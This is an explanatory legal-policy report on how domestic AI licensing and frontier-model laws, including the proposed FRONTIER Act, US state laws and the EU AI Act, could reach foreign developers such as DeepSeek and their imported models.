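# How domestic AI licensing reaches foreign developers and imported models

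## What a domestic licence can reach, and how foreign models arrive

AI licensing requires a company to get a government's permission before it builds, sells or runs certain AI models. Licensing proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify these by the amount of computation used in training, the process that produces a model from data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several such definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order and the EU AI Act's presumption that a model above 10^25 belongs in its top category.

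The main argument for licensing is that it lets an authority check a developer or a model before any harm occurs, whereas fines and lawsuits come afterwards. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, compared licensing with the permissions that governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They thought it warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities.

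Such a rule is easy to picture for a company with its headquarters, staff and bank accounts in the country, but many widely used models come from elsewhere. DeepSeek, for example, is a Chinese developer whose registered company name, given in *#DeepSeek 新聞* on the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, places it in Hangzhou. The large American developers are also foreign to a European government.

### Firm licences, model approvals and conditional access

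A firm licence is permission a company needs to develop or deploy frontier models, and it places continuing duties on the company as a whole. EU banking supervision works this way, since a bank needs authorisation to operate and the supervisor can revoke it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a detailed case for aiming AI rules at companies, but takes no position on whether the rules should include a licence. Under its proposal, the rules would be triggered by something like a company's yearly spending on AI research.

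Their main evidence against triggers based on training computation is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill with a computation threshold. They add that some dangers come from the company rather than any particular model, such as careless handling of algorithmic secrets or an insider who sabotages safety systems. An inspector has to look for those at the developer's premises, which is difficult when the premises are in another country.

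Model approval is permission that a particular model needs before anyone may offer it in a country, similar to the approval required for medicines and aircraft types. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) sets out a detailed version based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Before training, the developer applies for an authorisation that covers the model's details, the timetable, the expected capabilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator monitors the process and lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and if the results meet the requirements, the regulator issues a card with the conditions of deployment.

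*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise treats approval as separate permissions to train a model, release its weights, and offer access to it through a programming interface. A regulator can stop a developer from training a model only if it can reach that developer. Controls on release and access are more promising against a foreign developer, because the weights or the service must cross the border.

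Under conditional market access, a model may enter without prior permission, but the authority can restrict or withdraw it if the developer fails in its duties. The EU's AI Act is the main example. The literature does not distinguish these terms very clearly. Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. Their "deployment licence", which a developer would need for each new model, is a model approval.

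Most frontier licensing is still a proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions frontier AI bills in the US Congress, American states, Britain and China, and outlines a later stage in which only supervised developers could train risky models. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute before American agencies could run an approval scheme.

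Two efforts in Congress in 2026 stop short of a licensing requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text. Such a power would not in itself require developers to seek permission before release, so the draft as reported sounds closer to conditional market access than to model approval.

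### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers split a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law in American courts, sets them out:

- Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a law apply to certain people or conduct.
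- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to bring someone before the state's courts or tribunals.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance or punish its absence.

A state has broad power to make rules. It may base a rule on its territory, on the nationality of the person acting or of the victim, on a threat to its vital interests, or, for a few crimes such as piracy and genocide, on the nature of the crime alone. For AI licensing, territory matters most, because it can cover foreign conduct that has effects at home. The American Law Institute's current restatement of the law, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces in part, recognises a state's power to make law for conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory.

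The United States can regulate American companies wherever they act, so an American developer would not escape an American licence by training its models overseas. Because this power depends on the company's nationality, it does not help an American regulator deal with a company from Hangzhou.

A legislature can therefore require DeepSeek to hold a licence by writing an extraterritorial provision, a rule that applies to persons or conduct outside the country. The legal basis is clear for sales to customers in the country. It is weaker for training in China, since most of the domestic effect comes only when the model arrives. The drafter would have to argue that training already has a substantial effect in the country if the model is meant for that market or is dangerous enough to do harm across borders. An older version of the American restatement also included a test of whether applying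 the law abroad would be reasonable, but the US Supreme Court has declined to use it.

An American court can hear a case against an absent company only if the company has "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court added that a multinational not "essentially at home" in that place cannot be sued there over wrongs committed entirely overseas. A developer that sells subscriptions to Americans probably has enough contact for a case about those subscriptions, but one that only posts files for anyone in the world to download has much less.

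Foreign developers have the most protection against enforcement, because a state's power to enforce its laws is mainly territorial. According to the handbook, the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if Congress had the power to make the rule and the court had the power to hear the case. One state's officers also may not investigate or make arrests in another without its consent, so an American inspector would need China's agreement to check a licensee's security in Hangzhou.

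Justice Holmes stated the same limit in a 1911 Supreme Court opinion, writing that a state may punish someone for acts elsewhere that cause harm within its borders "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power." If a government fines an unlicensed developer that has no office, staff or money in the country, the rule and the judgment may both be valid, but nobody pays. The government can still give orders to the people and companies within its borders who bring the model to users. Who they are depends on how the model arrives.

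### One DeepSeek model, three routes

An imported model is one that a developer trained abroad and that people in the country use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates all the ways such a model can reach them. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview on 24 April 2026 in its own chat service, through its programming interface (API), and as open weights. The API lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and when a developer publishes them for download, anyone with the hardware can run the model without the developer.

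**The developer's own service.** On this route DeepSeek operates the model and decides what users get. In April, for instance, it announced that two older model names would stop working on 24 July. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reported that the company put the full version of V4-Pro into its API, app and website in August. A government that could give DeepSeek orders could control the service through DeepSeek alone. Otherwise, it has to turn to the app stores that distribute the app, the network operators that carry the traffic, and the domestic businesses that build the API into their own products.

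Those businesses are easy to overlook. DeepSeek's API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a software company can switch its product to V4-Pro with little work, and its customers may never see DeepSeek's name. Requests can also go through brokers such as OpenRouter, which passes them to many developers' models. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found the August version of V4-Pro there before he could find an announcement from DeepSeek.

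**A domestic cloud.** Because the weights are public, other companies can run V4-Pro on their own machines and sell access. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* catalogue entry lists the model as hosted on its cloud, Azure, with Microsoft managing the service and billing the customer. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page offers a trial under NVIDIA's own terms. This is the easiest route for an American authority to regulate, because Microsoft is a domestic company with a great deal to lose. A suitable law could require it to withdraw the model, keep records, or let officials test the copy it runs. A country whose cloud services come from abroad has less power over this route.

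A host may be unable to supply an independent account of how a model was trained. Microsoft's entry describes the training in DeepSeek's words ("We pre-train both models on more than 32T diverse and high-quality tokens"), and the same sentence appears on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page. An authority that wants to know more has to ask DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

**Downloaded weights.** DeepSeek put the preview weights on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, under the MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. This copyright licence involves no government and lets anyone use, change and pass on the files. The weights of the August version followed, and Willison gives their size as 893 gigabytes. Few personal computers could hold that in memory, so most of those running V4-Pro themselves are probably organisations with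 servers or customers who rent them. More people can run the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters to V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion.

Inside the country, an authority may find the website that hosts the files, the company that rents out the servers, and whoever runs the copy. It can order the website to remove the files, but copies people already have will keep working. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse once a model's files are released, and so encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release. For V4-Pro, that work would take place in China.

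A government can still regulate business users, whichever way a foreign model arrives. In November 2026, 鉅亨網 relayed a Reuters report that the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule needs no cooperation from a Chinese developer, but a company must know what its software contains, which is harder when the model is a modified copy. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, could not tell how an American order excluding DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement would apply to models that others had adapted from DeepSeek's.

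### Reach from training to use

Neither regime can stop a training run in Hangzhou unless the developer rents its computing power from a cloud in the regulating country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a duty to report large foreign cloud jobs. Model approval also gives the authority indirect influence over training, since it can refuse entry to a developer that will not document how it trained the model. This works only on developers who want access to the market, and the authority will have trouble checking the documents on site.

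Internal use means that a developer runs a model within the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues cited this as one reason to license development as well as deployment, since a model can do a lot before the public sees it. When DeepSeek announced V4, it said it was already using the model for in-house coding. No other country's approval rule would have applied to that work, because DeepSeek had not yet offered the model to anyone abroad.

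Approval gives the authority the most control at release, but the authority must decide what counts as a new model. DeepSeek's (2026) release list for programmers has five entries between 24 April and 17 October 2026. Microsoft's catalogue lists the April version of V4-Pro, which DeepSeek replaced in its own service in August, so the authority would have to specify which version of "V4-Pro" it was approving. Licensing the firm avoids that paperwork, but the main penalty, revoking the licence, hurts only a developer that needs one to reach its customers. The table assumes a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country.

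| Regime | Training | Internal use | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm licence | Almost none, unless the developer rents computing power in the country | Almost none; inspection needs the other state's consent | Partial: the authority can bar app stores and clouds from carrying an unlicensed firm's models | Partial: the authority can give orders to hosts and business users, but the developer's own duties depend on its cooperation |
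| Model approval | Indirect: the authority can demand evidence about training as the price of entry | None before the developer offers the model in the country | Strong for a domestic cloud, partial for the developer's own service, weak for weights published abroad | Strong for a domestic cloud, partial for the developer's own service, weak for copies that users already hold |

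## Writing a firm licence that covers developers abroad

To bring DeepSeek under a firm licence, a drafter needs some fact that connects the company to the country. The usual connections are establishment in the country, training models there, doing business there, and conduct abroad that has effects there. A statute can combine several of these.

Incorporation, the narrowest form of establishment, is the easiest to prove because it is recorded in a public register. But a licence limited to locally incorporated firms would not cover DeepSeek, which is incorporated in China. A broader test covers foreign developers that have opened a local office or subsidiary. The subsidiary may only sell subscriptions, so the law must also extend the duties to the parent company that builds the models. Even then, a developer can leave the regime by closing the office.

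A rule that requires a licence to train models in the country covers foreign developers that rent servers there, and the authority can get evidence from the cloud company that owns the servers. But the rule also gives every developer some reason to train abroad.

Requiring a licence for doing business in the country is the best test for imported models, because a developer that wants paying customers there cannot easily avoid it. DeepSeek charges for its API, so it does business with any American software company that pays for access. It is less clear whether DeepSeek does business in Texas when a hospital there downloads its free weights from Hugging Face. The drafter can settle this by defining "doing business" to include making a model available for free.

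Domestic effects are the broadest basis for covering foreign developers. American antitrust law, for example, covers foreign conduct that has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American trade. A similar AI law could cover a developer that offers no products or services to Americans, if it guards its weights so badly that criminals steal them and use them to attack an American power company. However, a developer must know in advance whether it needs a licence, and such effects appear only afterwards. They make more sense as grounds for using an emergency power than for requiring a licence.

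### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts assume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. This presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for interpreting statutes, so Congress can overcome it with clear wording.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court described two steps. A court first looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", roughly the conduct that Congress set out to regulate, and checks where that conduct took place. If it took place in the United States, the case can go ahead even if other conduct occurred abroad.

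The standard American phrase for a commercial hook, "interstate or foreign commerce", usually fails the first step. Congress often uses it because the Constitution gives it power over both kinds of commerce. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), an American working in Saudi Arabia accused an American employer of discrimination. The civil rights statute covered commerce between a state and any place outside it, but the Supreme Court held that such general language did not extend the law to a job overseas. Congress amended the statute the same year. The Court reasoned the same way in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), where Australians who had bought shares in Australia tried to sue under American securities law.

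Weeks after *Morrison*, Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over fraud cases brought by the government about foreign conduct with a "foreseeable substantial effect" in the United States. Because Congress wrote this as a rule about which cases courts may hear, defendants later argued that the underlying ban on fraud still did not cover conduct abroad. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2019. The drafter of an AI law can avoid the same dispute by writing the foreign reach into the duty itself, with a clause such as: a developer that makes a frontier model available to persons in the United States, with or without charge, is subject to this Act wherever it is established, and its duties extend to its training and internal use of that model in other countries.

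### Regulating the company

The drafter must also choose whether the law covers a developer because of its models or because of characteristics of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a company-based test, as in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They object to computation thresholds because a small model can be very capable, as the o1-mini case showed, and because computation is difficult to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or continue training a model after release. A statute has to specify whether each of these counts, and two states could choose different rules. Developers would also have a reason to count in whatever way keeps them below the threshold, which would push regulators into auditing training runs.

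On one view, the main purpose of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are. To do that, an authority needs to know about a developer's procedures and its work as a whole, and checking one finished model shows only part of this.

Much of the argument for licensing firms weakens when the developer has no presence in the country. Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind a small group of firms, five to ten in the United States by their estimate. An American authority can demand such a firm's accounts and question its staff, but it cannot compel a company in Hangzhou to hand over its accounts. For that company, a spending threshold is about as hard to check as a computation threshold. A spending threshold can also miss a developer that builds good models cheaply. Officials can test a model DeepSeek has released without asking DeepSeek for anything, which is a point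 in favour of rules about models.

Licensing the company has one advantage abroad, because a breach over one model can put the rest of the business at risk. Alibaba, the Chinese group behind the Qwen models, listed its shares in New York in 2014 and sells goods and cloud services in many countries. It has more to lose from a penalty on the whole group than a developer whose only American business is an API.

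### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The closest thing to a firm licence in the U.S. Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It followed a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released earlier that year. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

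The FRONTIER Act would apply to a "frontier developer", which it defines as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

Two higher tiers depend on the size of the company. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both tests to enter a tier, so one that spent $12 billion but earned $4 billion would be "large".

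The bill has no provision specifically about foreign developers. The word "foreign" appears only next to "commerce", and the bill lacks the kind of clause Congress has used to extend other statutes abroad. After *Morrison*, a court would probably find no clear indication of foreign reach and move on to the second step, deciding whether the relevant conduct happened in the United States. The answer could differ from duty to duty. The bill requires developers to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model, and if DeepSeek deploys one to American customers, the relevant conduct happens at least partly in the United States. The rules on development and internal use are easier to challenge, because a Chinese developer does both in China.

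The government would have two counterarguments. The bill's stated purpose includes oversight of "development" in foreign commerce, and its registration form has separate entries for a developer's principal place of business and its American offices, which suggests that the sponsors expected some developers to be headquartered abroad. An explicit clause would be much safer than relying on either argument.

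The commerce wording also narrows the bill's coverage, because a model counts only if someone makes it available or uses it "in interstate or foreign commerce". In *RJR Nabisco*, the Supreme Court required a link to commerce directly involving the United States. On that reading, a model that DeepSeek has trained and uses only inside China is not yet a frontier model under the bill, however much computation its training took. Duties could begin once the model reached Americans.

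Second, the bill counts only AI spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Chips bought from an American supplier and servers rented in Virginia would qualify, but salaries and electricity paid for in Hangzhou might not. The revenue test has no such limit, so a foreign developer's worldwide income counts in full while much of its spending may not count. If the sponsors want the size tiers to work for foreign companies, the bill should count spending wherever it occurs.

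A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If foreign developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to computation thresholds therefore applies to this bill too. The bill's company tiers apply only after a developer has trained a model above the threshold, and even a very large developer has no duties for models below it.

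### Registration and independent verifiers

Under section 4(k), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The duty would start a year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The statement must give:

- the company's name and any other names it uses
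- its principal place of business and any offices in the United States
- its owners, down to a 5 percent stake for a privately held company
- three contacts, the first of whom handles official inquiries

The developer pays a fee, renews the statement every year, and appears on a public list.

This requirement is closer to registering a company than to authorising a bank. A company may not operate without it, but the Under Secretary has no power to turn down a complete and accurate statement. When the developer is foreign, the ownership information may be the most useful part, since it could show who controls a private company abroad. The bill does not require any of the contacts to live in the United States or ask for an agent there who can accept legal papers.

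The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which a developer large enough to register could treat as a cost of doing business. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce section 4. This would matter more, because under federal court rules an injunction also binds those who knowingly act together with the defendant, so an American reseller of the developer's service might have to stop selling it.

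The bill does use the word "licence", but for a different group: the independent verification organisations, or IVOs, in section 5. A very large developer must hire one, and the Under Secretary decides which organisations qualify. The process has several steps:

1. The developer gives the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary on how well the company controls catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use.
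3. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it will do about any problems.
4. Within another seven days, the IVO gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends a summary and the opinion to the Under Secretary.

If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

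This arrangement could suit a foreign developer better than government inspection. American officers need China's consent to investigate in Hangzhou, while an IVO would go there under a contract with the company. China could still refuse visas or forbid the company to share its records, but the bill requires an IVO to describe any material limits on its access, so the Under Secretary would know what the IVO could not examine.

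An applicant to become an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and must report its funding. But it need not be American, and nothing in the bill expressly requires it to be independent of a foreign government. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap in the licensing regulations, but a drafter with foreign developers in mind would put the requirement in the statute.

### Emergency orders and the courts

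Section 8 comes closest to a power to stop a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's deployment or internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents such as an AI-run cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

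An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who, with actual notice of it, "acts in concert or participation" with them in the forbidden activity. That last category could reach American intermediaries. An app store that distributes DeepSeek's app under an agreement with DeepSeek probably acts in concert with it. A cloud company that runs its own copy of published weights has a better argument that it acts alone. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, but this would not widen the group of people it binds, so an American start-up could host a covered version and still argue that the order did not bind the company.

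Timing is a more serious problem. An order takes effect "upon service on the frontier developer", and the bill has no separate rule for anyone else. Read literally, the bill would let an American app store that knew about the order carry on until the government had formally delivered it to the developer. Formal delivery to a company in China can take months if the company does not cooperate, which would leave the emergency power of little use. The drafter could fix this by making an order bind people in the United States as soon as they receive notice.

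The penalties are much higher than those for failing to register, at up to $10 million per violation for each day and up to ten years in prison for a wilful breach. The Attorney General would enforce an order in the federal district court for the District of Columbia, which would have to order compliance once the government showed a breach or a threatened breach. It would also have exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to an order, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit. The bill does not name a court for sections 4 and 5, so the ordinary rules would apply, and these generally let a plaintiff sue a defendant from abroad in any federal district.

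Even if the licensing law names a court, that court can hear a case against an absent developer only if the developer has enough contact with the United States. In cases under federal law, a procedural rule lets a federal court consider the developer's contacts with the whole country if no state's courts would have jurisdiction over it. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limit in federal cases is not the same as the minimum-contacts test for state courts. A court would probably find that it had authority over a developer with thousands of paying American customers. Collecting a fine would still depend on the developer having assets or people in the United States.

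Section 8 may also hinder the government. It would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of a frontier developer does not exclude foreign companies, so a covered Chinese developer could sue if officials used some other power on that ground. Officials could still act on other grounds, such as spying or the handling of personal data.

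The FRONTIER Act is not law. Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee markup and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

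### Three foreign firms

Three invented companies show how the thresholds would work. None has an office in the United States, but each sells API access to American customers. The money columns cover 36 months and include affiliates. "US-linked" spending means payments for things like American chips and rented American servers.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for largest model | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
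| Revenue | $2 billion | $300 million | $20 billion |
| All AI development spending | $3 billion | $1.4 billion | $12 billion |
| US-linked part of that spending | $1 billion | $500 million | $3 billion |
| Tier if all spending counts | Not covered | Large | Very large |
| Tier if only US-linked spending counts | Not covered | Frontier developer only | Large |

Firm A has no duties under the bill, even though it is bigger than Firm B on both financial tests. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it either, because section 8 applies only to frontier models. If Firm A used another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for the same model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the bill would cover Firm A.

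Most of Firm B's duties depend on what "in interstate or foreign commerce" means. If all its spending counts, it must register, publish a risk-management framework, pay for a yearly audit, and send the Under Secretary regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If only the US-linked part counts, its main duties are to publish a report with each new frontier model and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

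Firm C reaches the top tier only when its parent group's figures are added to its own. If the developer itself earned $2 billion and spent $9 billion, and the parent group accounts for the rest, the developer alone would be large and would not need an IVO. The definition of an affiliate is therefore important. The bill describes a company that controls another "through an intermediary", without the usual words "directly or indirectly". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns the developer directly, with no holding company in between. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but the sponsors could correct it in a few words.

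The real Chinese developers look most like Firm A. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for a model's main training run as six operations per active parameter per token (a small piece of text). DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 32 trillion tokens, so the main run would have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations only if the model used about 520 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model used 37 billion of its 671 billion. If V4-Pro used a similar share, its main run took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, or a sixth of the threshold. Later training also counts, but it would have had to be about five times as large as the main run for the total to reach the threshold.

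The same calculation gives a lower figure for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Beijing company Moonshot. K2 used 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, also from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, so that model would have needed about 460 billion parameters per token to cross the threshold. These are rough estimates, and newer models may have used more computation.

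If Alibaba trains a model above 10^26, it would easily pass the revenue test for a very large developer. The spending test is less certain. In February 2025, Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Much of that pays for running services for customers, whereas the bill counts only spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI. Some of the rest may not count either, because it stays within China. It is also unclear whether Moonshot would be an affiliate whose figures are added to Alibaba's. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it held about 36 percent of Moonshot, but the bill does not define "control".

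### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The California law, SB 53, covers a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law's definition of a developer has no commerce requirement or spending test, so Alibaba would qualify once it passed the computation threshold, wherever it had spent its money.

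New York's RAISE Act has a more explicit territorial limit. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York. This wording clearly covers a foreign model once New Yorkers can use it, and it gives the developer fewer grounds to object that the state is regulating the whole world. California's law doesn't specify its territorial reach, so that is left to the courts, which presume that a California statute does not apply to conduct outside the state.

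The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the sponsors aimed its clause on state law at SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. But the clause covers more companies than the rest of the bill does. It would stop states from placing new duties on any "artificial intelligence developer" in matters of catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and that term includes companies that have never trained a frontier model. A state could not lower its threshold to cover a developer like Firm A, even though the federal law would not cover that developer either. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use its models.

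## Making approval of the model a condition of entry

Licensing a firm requires a legal link between the country and the developer, whereas a rule about models applies as soon as someone offers the model in the country. Rules for physical products work the same way. A country that crash-tests cars before sale treats Japanese and domestic cars alike, because both are sold there.

Making approval a condition of entry makes the statute easier to write, because offering a model to Americans happens in the United States and a court therefore has little reason to apply the presumption against extraterritoriality. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the AI Act as partly a product-safety law, with duties that fall on whoever controls the technology's entry into the European market.

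A rule of this kind can require approval before a model enters the market (model approval) or let models in on conditions (conditional market access). Under model approval, an unexamined model stays out, so a foreign developer that wants customers has to come forward with evidence. Conditional market access lets models go on sale before they are examined, so the authority has to contact the developer, ask for evidence and act if none arrives. These steps are much harder to take with a company abroad, such as one in Hangzhou. But approval makes every model wait, including harmless ones, and the authority needs enough skilled staff to keep the wait short.

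### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model in Europe without a prior licence or other official decision, as long as it carries out its duties under the Act. The same rule applies to imported models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* gives the current wording). The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, so DeepSeek is the provider of V4-Pro even without a European office.

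Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads this phrase and give nine examples, including an API, a public repository, a cloud service and an app in an app store. The examples cover all three of V4-Pro's routes to users. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that enforcement will follow them.

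The guidelines also treat everything the provider does to a model from the start of its main training run as one lifecycle. If DeepSeek built the August version of V4-Pro on the same run as the April preview, the two are one model, and DeepSeek has to update its paperwork instead of starting again. The duties applied to V4-Pro from the first day, because the rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Older models, such as DeepSeek's V3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

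### Systemic risk and notification

The Act imposes extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses this risk. The invented Firm A, which the American bill would not cover, would be well over the European threshold.

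V4-Pro is a closer case. The rough estimate of 1.7 × 10^25 operations puts its main training run above the threshold, but that holds only if the model uses more than about 52 billion parameters per token, so the true figure could be on either side. Later training also counts, as does computation spent generating private training data, including samples the developer discarded. The European Commission excludes failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose answers the developer used to teach this one. It accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error.

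A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computation in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins, so notification can fall due before training ends. This early deadline may not apply to a foreign developer, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a company with no plans to sell in Europe is not a provider there. A Chinese developer that trained a model for customers at home and decided a year later to offer it in Europe would probably owe no notice until that decision.

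When it notifies the Commission, DeepSeek could argue that V4-Pro is not among the most advanced models. It would have to supply the evidence, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. It could not rely on the safeguards it had added, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

If DeepSeek never sends a notification, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the company for failing to notify. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

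### The duties, and who escapes them

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation about training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack, and run evaluations that include adversarial testing.

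Because V4-Pro has an MIT licence, DeepSeek's duties in Europe depend heavily on whether the model is classified as having systemic risk. A provider that gives a model away under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties in Article 53 and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. If V4-Pro is classified that way, DeepSeek would have to meet every duty in Articles 53 to 55, rather than only providing a copyright policy and a training summary.

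Internal use can count as placing on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider's purely internal use is excluded only if the model does not have systemic risk. This could matter for a developer with staff in Europe, but it is hard to see how it would reach DeepSeek's in-house coding in Hangzhou before the release of V4-Pro.

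### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission's *Article 92* page lists source code among the things the Commission may ask for.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access can extend to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026.

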